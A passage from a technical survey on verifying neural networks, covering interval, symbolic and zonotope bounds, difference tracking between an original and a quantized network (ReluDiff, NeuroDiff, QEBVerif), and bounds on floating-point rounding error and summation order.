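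Training can still tighten the limits in practice. Gowal and colleagues trained image classifiers to do well on the limits from an interval pass, and this training adjusted the networks until those limits were tight. On handwritten digits whose pixels could each change by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the share of test images without a proof of correct classification fell to 8.05%, from 19.32% for the best earlier method. Someone who has not yet trained the original network could use this approach. For an existing network, the remaining option is to keep more information during the pass.

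### Keeping some of the dependence

Symbolic bounds describe each neuron by linear formulas in the inputs instead of by two numbers. The formulas are exact as long as no ReLU changes state. We can write z1 as 1.02x1 − 0.97x2 and z2 as −1.01x1 + 0.98x2, add them, and substitute the limits of the box only at the end, which gives the correct interval, [0.007, 0.011].

An unstable neuron, whose sum may be positive or negative, needs an approximation. Suppose the sum z lies in [−1, 3] and y = relu(z). No single line matches y over the whole range, but y is never above 0.75z + 0.75, the line that joins the two ends of its graph, and never below z or 0. A later calculation can use the first line as an upper bound for y and either of the other two as a lower bound.

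*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes such methods as a recursion. The method computes a lower bound on any weighted sum of a layer's neurons from the same kind of bound for the previous layer. At the input, a direct formula gives the exact minimum. To prove that one class scores higher than another, the method starts the recursion from the difference between their outputs.

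A zonotope keeps the dependence in a different form. It writes every neuron as a centre plus weighted noise terms, each of which can take any value from −1 to 1, and all neurons share the same terms. The inputs of the example become x1 = 0.7 + 0.1ε₁ and x2 = 0.2 + 0.1ε₂, and the hidden sums become:

- z1 = 0.520 + 0.102ε₁ − 0.097ε₂
- z2 = −0.511 − 0.101ε₁ + 0.098ε₂

Adding these gives 0.009 + 0.001ε₁ + 0.001ε₂. The noise terms almost cancel, and the range is again [0.007, 0.011].

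At an unstable ReLU the zonotope needs an extra noise term, because the output is not a linear function of the input. PyRAT replaces y = relu(z) with az + b/2 + (b/2)ε, where a = u/(u − l), b = −ul/(u − l) and ε is the new term. For z in [−1, 3], a and b are both 0.75, so y lies between the lines 0.75z and 0.75z + 0.75.

The methods can produce different bounds on the same value. Suppose a network has a connection that skips the ReLU and later uses it to compute z − y, where y = ReLU(z). The true value is z when z is negative and 0 otherwise, so it lies in [−1, 0].

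| Method | Interval for z − y |
|---|---|
| Plain intervals | [−4, 3] |
| Zonotope | [−1, 0.75] |
| Symbolic bounds, using y ≥ z | [−1, 0] |
| Symbolic bounds, using y ≥ 0 | [−1, 3] |

The last two rows show that symbolic bounds depend on the choice of line. For some other calculation, y ≥ 0 would be the better choice.

A zonotope can give looser bounds than a plain interval. For y, the zonotope above gives [−0.75, 3], while the interval rule gives [0, 3], because a ReLU output cannot be negative. PyRAT therefore runs an interval pass alongside its other methods by default and keeps only the values that lie within both sets of bounds.

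The gain is often largest at the final comparison. Lemesle and colleagues give an example in which y0 = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y1 = ε₀ + 2ε₁. The range of y0 is [−7, 3] and that of y1 is [−3, 3], so the intervals alone do not determine which output is larger. The difference y0 − y1 is 2ε₀ − 2, which lies in [−4, 0], so y0 never exceeds y1.

These methods take more computation than plain intervals. According to *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022), an interval pass in endpoint form takes as much computation as four evaluations of the network, while linear bounds require a number of evaluations proportional to the number of inputs. Zonotopes slow down as unstable neurons add noise terms. PyRAT can merge terms to save time, but this widens the bounds.

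Dependence also matters when we compare f with g, since both networks receive the same input. On the example box, the separate intervals for o1 are [0.31779, 0.71181] in f and [0.3, 0.7] in g, and subtracting them gives a bound of 0.41181 on the gap. The true gap never exceeds 0.01975, so we need to compute an interval for the difference directly to get a useful value of τ.

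## Bounding the difference between the two networks layer by layer

On the example box, subtracting g's interval for o1 from f's gives [−0.38221, 0.41181] for the difference, but the transfer needs τ below 0.15. Both output intervals are exact, so sharper bounds on either network would not help. The interval is too wide because the subtraction pairs f's value at (0.6, 0.3) with g's value at (0.8, 0.1), although both networks always receive the same input.

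Subtracting separately computed intervals can never help to transfer a decision from g to f. Suppose separate passes put output i of f in [lᵢ, uᵢ] and output i of g in [pᵢ, qᵢ]. Based on these intervals alone, f's output for the winning class c may be as much as q_c − l_c lower than g's, and its output for a rival j may be as much as u_j − p_j higher. To transfer the decision, g's lead of c over j must exceed the sum of the two, which is (q_c − p_j) + (u_j − l_c). But that lead is at most q_c − p_j, so it can exceed the sum only if l_c is greater than u_j, in which case the intervals for f already prove that c beats j without g.

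### A recursion for the difference

The alternative is to compute the difference at every layer, while it is still small. Let a_f and a_g be the activations that enter a layer in the two networks, and let δ = a_f − a_g. The layer computes W_f a_f + b_f in one network and W_g a_g + b_g in the other. Subtracting these, then adding and subtracting W_f a_g, gives

z_f − z_g = W_f δ + (W_f − W_g) a_g + (b_f − b_g).

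The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers. The other two are the difference that this layer's rounding adds. To bound the sum over a region, we need an interval for each entry of δ and one for each activation of g, which an ordinary interval pass provides. At the input, δ is zero because both networks receive the same input.

On the example box the calculation runs as follows:

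- Before ReLU, the first hidden neurons differ by 0.02x1 + 0.03x2, which lies in [0.015, 0.025].
- The second hidden neurons differ by −0.01x1 − 0.02x2, which lies in [−0.014, −0.008].
- The first hidden neuron is on throughout the box in both networks, so its difference passes through ReLU unchanged. The second is off in both, so its difference becomes 0.
- The difference in o1 is 0.99 × [0.015, 0.025] − 0.01 × [0.3, 0.7], or [0.00785, 0.02175].
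- The difference in o2 is −0.02 × [0.015, 0.025] − 0.02 × [0.3, 0.7], or [−0.0145, −0.0063].

The weight gap is therefore at most 0.02175. Under the 2τ rule, g's lead must exceed 0.0435. It is at least 0.3, so the decision transfers even with an additional arithmetic gap of up to 0.128. The recursion bounds only the weight gap, so the arithmetic gap requires a separate bound.

We could also have added and subtracted W_g a_f, which gives W_g δ + (W_f − W_g) a_f + (b_f − b_g). For o1 this form produces [0.00781, 0.02179], which is almost the same. Both intervals are valid, so a tool can compute both and keep the overlap. The true range is [0.00985, 0.01975]. The overlap is wider because the recursion treats the incoming difference and the activation as independent, although both depend on x1 and x2.

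The recursion also works on the lead itself. If we merge the comparison into the last layer, the lead of class 1 is 1.01h1 − 0.98h2 in f and h1 − h2 in g. The same steps show that f's lead exceeds g's by at least 0.018 everywhere in the box.

### What ReLU does to a difference

The example avoided the harder case, in which a neuron may be on for some inputs and off for others. It helps that ReLU never enlarges a difference. For any numbers a and b,

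|relu(a) − relu(b)| ≤ |a − b|.

To prove this, suppose a is at least b. If neither is negative, ReLU changes neither number and the difference stays a − b. If neither is positive, both become 0 and so does the difference. If a is positive and b is negative, the difference becomes a, which is less than a − b. Swapping a and b covers the remaining cases. In every case, the new difference also lies between 0 and the old one.

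This lemma is enough for a simple bound with one number per neuron. Let d list the largest possible absolute difference for each incoming neuron, and let m list the largest absolute activation of each in g. The differences after the layer, with or without ReLU, are at most

|W_f| d + |W_f − W_g| m + |b_f − b_g|.

On the example box this gives 0.0322 for o1 and 0.0286 for o2. These are looser than the intervals above but still far below 0.15.

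Knowing whether each neuron is on or off gives tighter bounds. In the table, a neuron's sum before ReLU lies in [l_f, u_f] in f and in [l_g, u_g] in g, and the sum in f minus the sum in g lies in [l, u].

| Neuron in f | Neuron in g | Difference after ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| on | on | [l, u] |
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | [l_f, u_f] |
| off | on | [−u_g, −l_g] |
| unstable | off | [0, u_f] |
| off | unstable | [−u_g, 0] |
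| on | unstable | [min(l_f, l), min(u_f, u)] |
| unstable | on | [max(−u_g, l), max(−l_g, u)] |
| unstable | unstable | [max(−u_g, min(l, 0)), min(u_f, max(u, 0))] |

The row for a neuron that is on in f and unstable in g shows how these entries arise. Let z be the sum in f and d the difference between the sums, so the sum in g is z − d. After ReLU the difference is z − relu(z − d), which equals d when z − d is positive and z otherwise, so it is the smaller of z and d.

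The last row is the most common source of error, but it is still much better than subtracting the two networks' separate intervals. For x between −1 and 1, the true range of relu(2.1x) − relu(2x) is [0, 0.1]. Subtracting the separate intervals, [0, 2.1] and [0, 2], gives [−2, 2.1]. The last row gives [−0.1, 0.1], which is the range of the difference before ReLU, 0.1x.

### ReluDiff and NeuroDiff

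This approach to comparing networks dates from 2020. Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, derived the recursion and the nine on/off cases for pairs of ReLU networks with the same layout and different weights. Their purpose was to check a compressed network against the original before deploying the compressed one. They therefore subtracted f from g, which only reverses the signs. (Their published rule for two unstable neurons was looser on one side than the last row of the table. They noted that a tighter limit could be derived but that they had not proved it when they submitted the paper.)

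One of their tests compares a network with itself. If W_f = W_g and b_f = b_g, every term of the recursion is zero, so ReluDiff proves in under a second that the outputs are identical. The researchers also joined the two copies into one large network that outputs the difference, and ran two verifiers built for single networks on it. ReluVal ran out of time after several hours. DeepPoly could not prove the result however long it ran, because it approximates each unstable ReLU once and does not refine the approximation. The joined network encodes the fact that both copies share an input, but the approximations in the hidden layers lose most of that information.

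If the first pass does not prove the bound, ReluDiff splits the input region in two and tries again on each part. It chooses which input to split by estimating how strongly each one affects the difference between the networks. An input can strongly affect both outputs but barely affect the difference between them, and splitting it would then do little to tighten the bound.

To test ReluDiff, Paulsen and colleagues reduced the weights of 49 networks from 32-bit to 16-bit floating point. They tried to prove 842 bounds on the output gap, allowing 30 minutes for each. ReluDiff proved 745, compared with 413 for ReluVal, the better of the two existing tools. On one set of 42 ACAS Xu problems, ReluDiff took less than a minute and ReluVal took over six hours. ReluDiff was faster because it needed fewer splits, examining about 66,000 subregions while ReluVal examined more than 66 million.

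When every pixel could change by 3 grey levels out of 255, ReluDiff proved all 100 bounds for a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons and for one with two layers of 512, but only 22 of 100 for one with four layers of 1,024. Each bound limited the difference between the two networks' scores to 1. Scores typically ran from −10 to 10, and a digit would have to lead by more than 2 for the decision to carry over.

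These experiments provide limited evidence about a coarsely rounded g. Cutting a weight to 16 bits changes it by at most about one part in a thousand, whereas rounding it to a whole number can change it by 0.5. The researchers also checked only the target class's output. The 2τ rule needs bounds on the other classes' outputs too, so a user would have to check every output or directly bound the target class's lead over the others.

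In the same year, Paulsen and Wang (2020), in *NEURODIFF*, improved how the method handles unstable neurons. When ReluDiff meets one, it often replaces a formula in the inputs with two fixed numbers, and later layers can no longer cancel related terms. NeuroDiff keeps a formula. If the difference Δ before ReLU ranges from a negative number l to a positive number u, the difference after ReLU lies between

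(Δ − u) × (−l)/(u − l) and (Δ − l) × u/(u − l).

These limits are valid because the result always lies between 0 and Δ. In the worked example, the first neuron has Δ = 0.1x1 − 0.1x2, with both inputs between −2 and 2, so Δ ranges from −0.4 to 0.4. ReluDiff keeps only the interval [−0.4, 0.4]. NeuroDiff keeps 0.05x1 − 0.05x2, plus or minus 0.2, which still depends on the inputs and is half as wide for any given input.

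NeuroDiff can also give the difference at an unstable neuron its own symbol. If two neurons in the next layer both use that difference, and the output subtracts one from the other, the symbol partly cancels. Each new symbol enlarges the matrices NeuroDiff multiplies, so NeuroDiff limits the number of symbols and assigns them first to unstable neurons in early layers, where errors have the most layers left to grow through.

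The worked example has two hidden layers of two neurons each, and g rounds every weight to a whole number. The successive improvements give these bounds on the output difference:

| Method | Bound on g − f |
|---|---|
| Separate symbolic bounds, then subtraction | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| Difference tracking in ReluDiff | [−3.1101, 2.5600] |
| With NeuroDiff's linear limits | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| With new symbols as well | [−1.65, 1.18] |

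Tracking the difference at all accounts for most of the gain. The last row would still require a lead above 3.3 under the 2τ rule, because rounding to whole numbers is coarse and the inputs range widely. On the 49 networks from the earlier study, again with weights cut to 16 bits, Paulsen and Wang report that NeuroDiff was up to 1,000 times faster than ReluDiff and up to 5 times more accurate.

### Rounded and clamped activations

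ReluDiff and NeuroDiff assume that only the weights differ. If g also rounds its activations, each neuron adds its own rounding error. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) extended difference tracking to such networks and added an exact method for cases where the bounds are too loose. Zhang, Song and Sun too wanted to know how far a deployed quantized network can stray from the original, and the size of that gap is the same whichever network one starts from.

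Values in the rounded network have F bits after the binary point, so they lie on a grid with spacing 2^−F. Each hidden neuron rounds its weighted sum to this grid and clips the result to between 0 and t, the largest available value. For example, four bits with two after the point give the values 0, 0.25, 0.5 and so on up to t = 3.75.

Rounding moves a sum by at most half the grid spacing, so the recursion allows for this by subtracting 2^−(F+1) from the lower limit and adding it to the upper limit at every hidden neuron. The output layer does not round and needs no allowance. In a small example from the paper, with two inputs, two hidden neurons and the four-bit grid above, the allowance is 0.125 per neuron and the final interval for g − f is [−0.245, 0.118]. Without the allowance, the interval's width would fall from 0.36 to about 0.12, so rounding the activations causes about two-thirds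 of the width.

Clamping at t affects the difference more, because the ReLU lemma no longer applies. Suppose a neuron's sum is 5 in both networks. ReLU leaves it at 5 in the original, but the clamp reduces it to 3.75 in the quantized copy, so the difference grows from 0 to 1.25. The tool therefore has to determine whether each quantized neuron may fall below 0, exceed t, or both. A neuron in f has three possible states and a neuron in g has six, so there are 18 combinations instead of nine. For example, if the original neuron is on and the quantized one is never negative but may exceed t, the difference g − f is the smaller of t − z_f and the difference before clamping.

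Quantized inputs add another complication because the two networks can scale the same whole-number input differently. In the small example, g scales the input 9 to 9/16 and f scales it to 9/15, so the recursion starts from a nonzero difference. Zhang and colleagues also define the input region as a set of whole-number points. This suits pixels, but if the original network takes continuous measurements, the guarantee would not cover inputs between those points.

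### Interval bounds, symbolic bounds and an exact search

QEBVerif first tries a quick proof using bounds that it can compute in two ways. The interval version applies the recursion with plain numbers. At each neuron, it also subtracts one network's range from the other's and keeps only the overlap between the two results, so its bounds are never looser than those from subtraction alone.

The symbolic version bounds each neuron of each network between two linear formulas in the inputs, adding or subtracting half a grid step for every rounding. It subtracts the formulas for f from those for g before substituting the limits of the box. Terms that the two networks share then cancel, just as subtracting 2x from 2.1x leaves 0.1x. The clamp also needs linear bounds, which the tool chooses to keep the area between them small.

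If the bounds fail to prove the required limit ε, QEBVerif turns the question into a mixed-integer linear program. The constraints describe both networks, the permitted inputs and an output difference of at least ε in either direction. If no solution exists, ε is a valid bound, while any solution gives an input where the outputs differ by at least that much. The tool uses the intervals from the first attempt to remove on/off choices that cannot occur, and it can add the difference intervals of hidden neurons as extra constraints. Given enough time, this search always settles the question, but it has to handle the full original network, as does the SMT encoding of Eleftheriadis and colleagues.

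Zhang and colleagues tested five digit classifiers on 30 images. Each pixel could change by 3 grey levels, and each image was tested with five limits ε (1, 2, 4, 6 and 8), which makes 150 tasks per network. The table gives the results with 8 bits and without the exact search. Each entry shows the average width of the difference interval for the predicted class, then the number of tasks proved.

| Hidden layers | Separate bounds, subtracted | Interval recursion | Symbolic difference |
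|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 100 neurons | 7.95; 64 | 0.89; 135 | 1.02; 136 |
| 2 × 100 | 24.58; 0 | 5.99; 66 | 2.14; 108 |
| 3 × 100 | 55.42; 0 | 40.84; 0 | 3.48; 86 |
| 2 × 512 | 32.43; 1 | 8.99; 50 | 2.39; 128 |
| 4 × 1,024 | 226.1; 0 | 226.1; 0 | 6.20; 27 |

The interval recursion works as well as the symbolic version with one hidden layer, but with four large layers it is no better than subtracting the two networks' separate ranges, because the difference intervals have grown so wide that the separate ranges give tighter bounds. The symbolic version keeps the intervals narrow through more layers but takes about twice as long. It needed an average of 1.35 seconds per task on the smallest network and 274 seconds on the largest.

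Coarser grids can reverse the ranking, so that the interval recursion does better than the symbolic version. On a 4-bit copy of an ACAS Xu network, which has six hidden layers of 50 neurons, the interval recursion proved 15 of 25 tasks at the smallest perturbation and the symbolic version proved none. The bounds had an average width of 0.70 with the interval recursion and 145.7 with the symbolic version. At 4 bits each rounding can add an error of 1/8, and the linear formulas carry all these errors forward through six layers, but the separate range of a quantized neuron can never extend beyond [0, 3.75]. With 10 bits the symbolic version proved all 25 tasks and the interval recursion proved none.

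The researchers tried the exact search on the four smaller digit classifiers and on one ACAS Xu network at the three smallest perturbations, allowing an hour per task. The symbolic bounds alone proved 60.19% of the 2,700 tasks. The exact search raised the share of settled tasks to 85.67%, and adding the difference intervals as constraints raised it to 88.59%, or 79 more tasks. The extra constraints slowed some searches, and the researchers think the solver's internal heuristics are the cause.

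A high share of proved tasks does not mean that most decisions would transfer. Transferring a decision using a proved bound of ε = 8 requires a lead of more than 16. These tasks, like ReluDiff's experiments, also concern only the output for the predicted class.

### One rule for rounding and clamping

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) replaces the linear formulas with zonotopes. It treats the rounding and clamping in a quantized neuron as a single staircase function, flat at 0, rising in steps of 1 and flat again at the top. It encloses the staircase in the narrowest possible sloping strip, which needs only one new noise term. If rounding and clamping were handled one after the other, each step would add a noise term and its own overestimate.

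If the sum lies in [−2, 3], measured in grid steps, and the largest available value is well above 3, the strip is 0.667x + 0.5, plus or minus 0.833. Rounding first would widen the range to [−2.5, 3.5], and the usual zonotope rule for ReLU would then give a total error of plus or minus 1.02. If the whole range lies between the two flat parts and crosses at least one step, the strip is x plus or minus 0.5.

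A sloping strip includes impossible values, such as activations below 0. The constrained version of the method excludes them by adding two inequalities on the noise terms for each unstable neuron. It must then solve two linear programs to find the range of each output, whereas a plain zonotope needs only addition.

Debbas and colleagues compared both versions with QEBVerif's symbolic bounds on ten ACAS Xu networks, using 6, 8 and 10 bits and one central input. The radius is how much each input may change, in units of 1/256. Each entry is the average width of the error bound.

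| Radius | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained zonotope | Plain zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.5 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 14.9 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| 13 | 74.0 | 111.9 | 175.0 |
| 19 | 194.4 | 326.5 | 512.2 |
| 26 | 435.0 | 705.6 | 1,108.4 |

At radii 3 and 6, the constrained zonotopes had average widths roughly 70–85% smaller than the symbolic bounds and took 65–80% less time. From radius 13 onwards, the symbolic bounds were tighter. Between radius 3 and radius 26, the average time rose from 94 to 691 milliseconds for the constrained zonotopes and from 422 to 660 for the symbolic bounds. Plain zonotopes took at most 3 milliseconds at any radius and were nearly 300 times faster than the symbolic bounds on average. The constrained zonotopes' advantage at small radii also depends on the number of bits in the grid. At radius 6, they had a width of 5.1 with 6 bits, against 34.3 for the symbolic bounds,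 but with 10 bits the symbolic bounds were slightly tighter, at 2.8 against 3.7. The comparison leaves out QEBVerif's exact search.

The method passes one zonotope through f and another through g, with separate noise terms, and subtracts them only at the end. Because the noise terms are separate, nothing can cancel, and the width of the result is the sum of the two output widths. The result can still be tighter than the symbolic bounds on a small region, where neither output varies much and each zonotope preserves the dependence inside its own network. The symbolic bounds benefit from cancellation but accumulate large rounding allowances on a coarse grid. On a large region, the outputs vary far more than the networks differ, so cancellation matters more. At radius 19, the zonotope widths changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits, which suggests that they came almost entirely from variation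 in the outputs rather than from quantization error.

The researchers also tried giving both networks the same noise terms at the input, but the average width barely changed, from 361.11 to 361.18. This is probably because each network still added its own terms at unstable neurons, and those could not cancel. Teuber, Kern and colleagues avoid this by using zonotopes that track the relationship between the two networks throughout.

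A fast bound on the quantized network's error is useful to someone who deploys that network, however the bound was computed. But separate zonotopes have the same limitation as separate intervals for someone who has verified g and wants to transfer the decision to f. Whenever their difference is small enough to satisfy the margin rule, the zonotope for f already proves the decision by itself. The rule for rounding and clamping could still help if a method combined it with difference tracking.

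Even the smallest average width in the comparison, 1.4, exceeds the range of ACAS Xu scores, which Paulsen and colleagues give as −0.5 to 0.5. Such averages depend heavily on the networks and inputs. At radius 6 with 8 bits, Debbas and colleagues measured a mean symbolic width of 7.6 over all outputs of ten networks, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported 0.16 for the predicted output of one network, averaged over five inputs.

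## Bounding the error of floating-point arithmetic

Difference tracking bounds the weight gap, but an output gap bound τ must also cover the arithmetic gap, which is the distance between the exact value f(x) and the floating-point result f̂(x). The usual way to bound this distance is to count how many times the hardware can round each term of a sum.

### The error in one neuron

Suppose a neuron adds three products from left to right. Each multiplication and each addition returns the exact result times a factor 1 + δ, where δ is at most u in size, so the hardware computes

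[(w₁x₁(1 + δ₁) + w₂x₂(1 + δ₂))(1 + δ₃) + w₃x₃(1 + δ₄)](1 + δ₅).

Multiplying this out leaves the first product with three factors, (1 + δ₁)(1 + δ₃)(1 + δ₅), and the third with two. A sum of n products takes n − 1 additions, so no product can collect more than n factors, one from its own multiplication and at most one from each addition. The computed sum is therefore

w₁x₁(1 + θ₁) + … + wₙxₙ(1 + θₙ),

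where each θ is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 in size. If nu is less than 1, this is no larger than

γₙ = nu/(1 − nu),

because (1 + u)ⁿ ≤ e^(nu) ≤ 1/(1 − nu). The error of the sum is then at most

γₙ(|w₁x₁| + … + |wₙxₙ|).

A bias counts as one more term, the product of the bias and 1. For three terms, γ₃ is about 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.0015 in 16-bit. The condition nu < 1 fails in 16-bit arithmetic when a neuron has 2,048 or more terms.

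The bound is proportional to the sum of the terms' absolute values, which can be far larger than the result. In the earlier sum of 2²⁴, 1 and −2²⁴, the absolute values add up to about 2²⁵. The bound for the two 32-bit additions is therefore about 4, while the actual error was 1.

### Carrying the error through the layers

A neuron in a later layer rounds its own sum and also receives inputs that already contain errors. Bhattacharjee and colleagues combine the two effects in a lemma. Let h_ℓ be the exact activations of layer ℓ, and let ε_ℓ list an error bound for each of its neurons. The network receives its input exactly, so ε₀ = 0, and for each later layer

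ε_ℓ = |W_ℓ| ε_{ℓ−1} + γₙ(|W_ℓ|(|h_{ℓ−1}| + ε_{ℓ−1}) + |b_ℓ|),

where n is the number of inputs to a neuron plus one for the bias.

The term |W_ℓ| ε_{ℓ−1} bounds the error carried over from the previous layer, assuming the worst case in which all the errors shift the sum in the same direction. The rest bounds the layer's own rounding error by γₙ times the sum of the absolute values of the terms. This sum uses |h_{ℓ−1}| + ε_{ℓ−1} because the hardware multiplies the weights by the computed activations rather than the exact ones, and the computed activations can be that large. ReLU adds no error because it involves no rounding and never enlarges the difference between two inputs.

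The lemma assumes that every operation uses 32-bit arithmetic with rounding to nearest, that no result overflows or underflows, and that nu is below 1 in each layer. A result overflows when it is too large for the format and underflows when it is too close to zero to keep full relative precision. The lemma holds for any order of additions. W_ℓ and b_ℓ are the stored weights and biases.

The formula gives a bound for one input. To cover a region, we replace |h_{ℓ−1}| with the largest absolute values that an interval pass allows. This is safe because the formula can only increase when an activation grows in size. (The program that evaluates the formula must round its own results upwards, or calculate with exact fractions.)

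On the example box, x1 is at most 0.8 and x2 at most 0.3. If we treat the decimal weights as the stored ones, the 32-bit calculation is:

- In the first hidden neuron, the absolute terms add up to at most 1.02 × 0.8 + 0.97 × 0.3 = 1.107. Multiplying by γ₃ gives an error of at most 2.0 × 10⁻⁷.
- The sum in the second hidden neuron is at most −0.312. An error this small cannot make it positive, so the hardware outputs exactly 0, as does the exact evaluation.
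- For o1, the inherited error is 0.99 × 2.0 × 10⁻⁷. Since h1 is at most 0.719, the new rounding error is at most γ₃ × 0.99 × 0.719, or about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. The total is below 3.3 × 10⁻⁷.
- For o2, the same steps give less than 10⁻⁸.

In 16-bit arithmetic the bound on o1 is about 2.7 × 10⁻³. We add the arithmetic gap for each precision to the weight gap of 0.02175 from difference tracking. Under the 2τ rule, g must then lead by more than about 0.0435 if f runs in 32-bit arithmetic and about 0.049 if it runs in 16-bit. Its lead is at least 0.3, so the decision carries over to f in both cases.

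The 16-bit figure covers only rounding during the run. Converting the weights to 16 bits also changes each weight by up to one part in 2,048. That change counts toward the weight gap, so we would have to compare g with the converted weights.

The input may be rounded as well. A reading of 0.8 has no exact binary form, so the network receives a nearby number. For a network whose input is a rounded income, Bhattacharjee and colleagues add to the bound the largest change that rounding the input could cause in the exact output. In the example, this adds about 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ to the 32-bit bound on o1. The bound must also cover rounded inputs that land just outside the original region.

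### How pessimistic the bound is

A worst-case bound assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and that none of them cancel. The three-digit machine from the first section has a unit roundoff of 0.005. At the input (0.8, 0.5), the layered bound on the error in o1 is about 0.025, but the actual error is 0.00031, about 80 times smaller. Three of the four operations that led to o1 happened to be exact.

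We can tighten the bound without losing the guarantee by leaving out roundings that cannot occur. The example has no biases, so each hidden sum needs γ₂ instead of γ₃. In the output layer, the second hidden neuron contributes an exact zero, and adding zero causes no rounding, so the only rounding is in the product 0.99h1. The 32-bit bound on o1 then falls from 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.8 × 10⁻⁷.

The reduction can be larger when a layer has many inactive neurons. For one group of networks that calculate tax, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found bounds of up to $19.70 when they counted all 32 hidden neurons, and at most $2.63 when they left out neurons that could not switch on.

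### When the error is exactly zero

Rounding does not change the result of an operation if the number format can represent that result exactly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use this fact to prove that, for some networks, floating-point evaluation gives the same output as exact arithmetic, regardless of the order of the additions.

Their theorem applies to a finite set of inputs and places every number in a layer on a grid. If the inputs to the layer are whole multiples of 2⁻ᵃ and the weights are whole multiples of 2⁻ᵏ, every product is a whole multiple of 2⁻ᵉ, where e = a + k. The biases must be multiples of 2⁻ᵉ too. For each neuron, let M be the sum of the absolute products and the absolute bias, measured in units of 2⁻ᵉ. The error is exactly zero if two conditions hold in every layer:

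- M is at most 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, for every neuron and every input in the set.
- The exponent e lies between −103 and 149.

A 32-bit floating-point number can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ in magnitude. Each product, and the sum of any subset of the terms, is a whole number of grid units no larger than M in magnitude, so the format represents it exactly. The limits on e prevent overflow and keep the grid spacing no smaller than the smallest positive number the format can hold. Each layer's outputs lie on the next layer's input grid, so the same argument applies throughout the network.

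Suppose we round the weights of the example to multiples of 1/32 and allow inputs between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/256. The weights 1.02 and 0.97 become 33/32 and 31/32. M is at most 33 × 256 + 31 × 256 = 16,384 in the first hidden neuron and at most 278,272 in the output layer. Both are far below the limit, so a 32-bit machine evaluates this rounded network without error.

The original network does not satisfy the condition. Its stored weight of 1.02 is 2,139,095 × 2⁻²¹, and multiplying it by an input of 205/256 gives about 439 million grid units, 26 times the limit. Trained weights usually use most of the available digits, so the theorem is more likely to apply to g than to f. The theorem can still help with f if some layers have simple weights, since those layers add no rounding error and only the others need the layered bound.

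The limit depends on the number format, so a network can be exact on one machine and inexact on another. A 16-bit number has 11 significant binary digits, so the same argument requires M to be at most 2,048. The network with weights in steps of 1/32 exceeds this in its first layer.

### Settings that invalidate the bound

Both results assume 32-bit operations, but machine-learning software does not always use them for a network stored in 32 bits. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list several settings that break their assumptions:

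- TF32 matrix units, which use a narrower format inside matrix products;
- autocast, which converts some operations to 16-bit formats automatically;
- fast-math options that rearrange a calculation into lower precision;
- Winograd and fast Fourier transform methods for convolution, which compute intermediate values that do not appear in the ordinary sum of products.

The exactness theorem also requires gradual underflow, which keeps numbers very close to zero at reduced precision. Some software replaces these numbers with zero to save time. Murray shows that an error bound can allow for either behaviour by adding a small absolute error for each product. With gradual underflow, this error is at most 2⁻¹⁵⁰ in 32-bit arithmetic and 2⁻²⁵, or about 3 × 10⁻⁸, in 16-bit arithmetic.

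A bound derived for one precision can be wrong by a large factor in another, because the unit roundoff in 16-bit arithmetic is 8,192 times that in 32-bit. If the hardware multiplies in one format and adds in another, we can adapt the derivation of γₙ by giving each factor the unit roundoff of the operation that produced it. Using the coarser format's unit roundoff throughout is also safe, provided the calculation is a sum of products.

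Running the verifier in higher precision does not help because, as Szász and colleagues point out, even a verifier with perfect arithmetic would analyze the exact evaluation, not the rounded one that the deployed machine performs.

### Why the order of additions matters

An interval pass with outward rounding already seems to allow for rounding. Szász and colleagues proved two propositions that show how far this protection goes, stated for a plain sum of numbers, which is a special case of what every neuron computes.

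With outward rounding, an interval evaluation contains both the exact sum and the floating-point result of adding the numbers in the same order and format.

If the machine may add the terms in any order, then for some inputs and some order of evaluation it can produce a result outside the interval.

In 64-bit arithmetic, the computed sum of 2⁵³, 1 and 1 depends on the order of addition, because the available numbers just above 2⁵³ are 2 apart. A verifier that computes (1 + 1) + 2⁵³ never has to round, so its interval is the single point 2⁵³ + 2. A machine that computes (2⁵³ + 1) + 1 first gets 2⁵³ + 1, which is halfway between two available numbers and rounds down to 2⁵³. Adding the second 1 rounds down to 2⁵³ again. The verifier's interval therefore contains the exact sum but not the machine's result.

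If the verifier had used the machine's order, outward rounding would have given [2⁵³, 2⁵³ + 4], which contains both answers. But the order is hard to know on many systems. Szász and colleagues report that it can depend even on memory size and on how many inputs the network processes at once.

One could look for the summation orders that give the smallest and largest possible results and use those results as the lower and upper limits. The propositions show that this would work, but no simple sorting rule finds the right orders. For 2⁵³, 1.25, 1.25 and 1.25, adding from largest to smallest gives 2⁵³ + 6, while adding the small numbers first gives 2⁵³ + 4. Szász and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that finding the extreme orders is NP-hard in general.

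Symbolic bounds and zonotopes do not avoid the problem. A sum of constants does not depend on the inputs, so symbolic methods reduce to ordinary interval arithmetic. Some zonotope tools add an allowance for rounding at each addition, but Szász and colleagues show that this also misses possible results for some inputs. Their experiments confirmed that verifiers that do not account for the deployed machine's precision and order of operations can report a property as proved when the running network violates it.

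### Why γₙ survives reordering

The derivation of γₙ used a particular order of addition, but the bound holds for any order, including one that changes between runs. Summing n terms always takes n − 1 additions, so no term can pass through more than n − 1, and the sum of the terms' absolute values does not depend on the order. The bound also covers fused multiply-add instructions, which produce fewer rounding factors because they round only once after a multiplication and an addition.

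The sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 shows that the bound cannot be much smaller. It has no multiplications, and each term passes through at most two additions, so the bound, γ₂ times the sum of the terms' absolute values, is just over 2. The computed result, 2⁵³, is off by exactly 2.

A bound that holds for any order of addition is looser than necessary when the actual order is favourable. If a machine adds 1,024 products in pairs, then adds the resulting sums in pairs, and so on, each product passes through only ten additions. If that order were guaranteed, the bound could use γ₁₁ instead of the γ₁₀₂₄ required for an unknown order.

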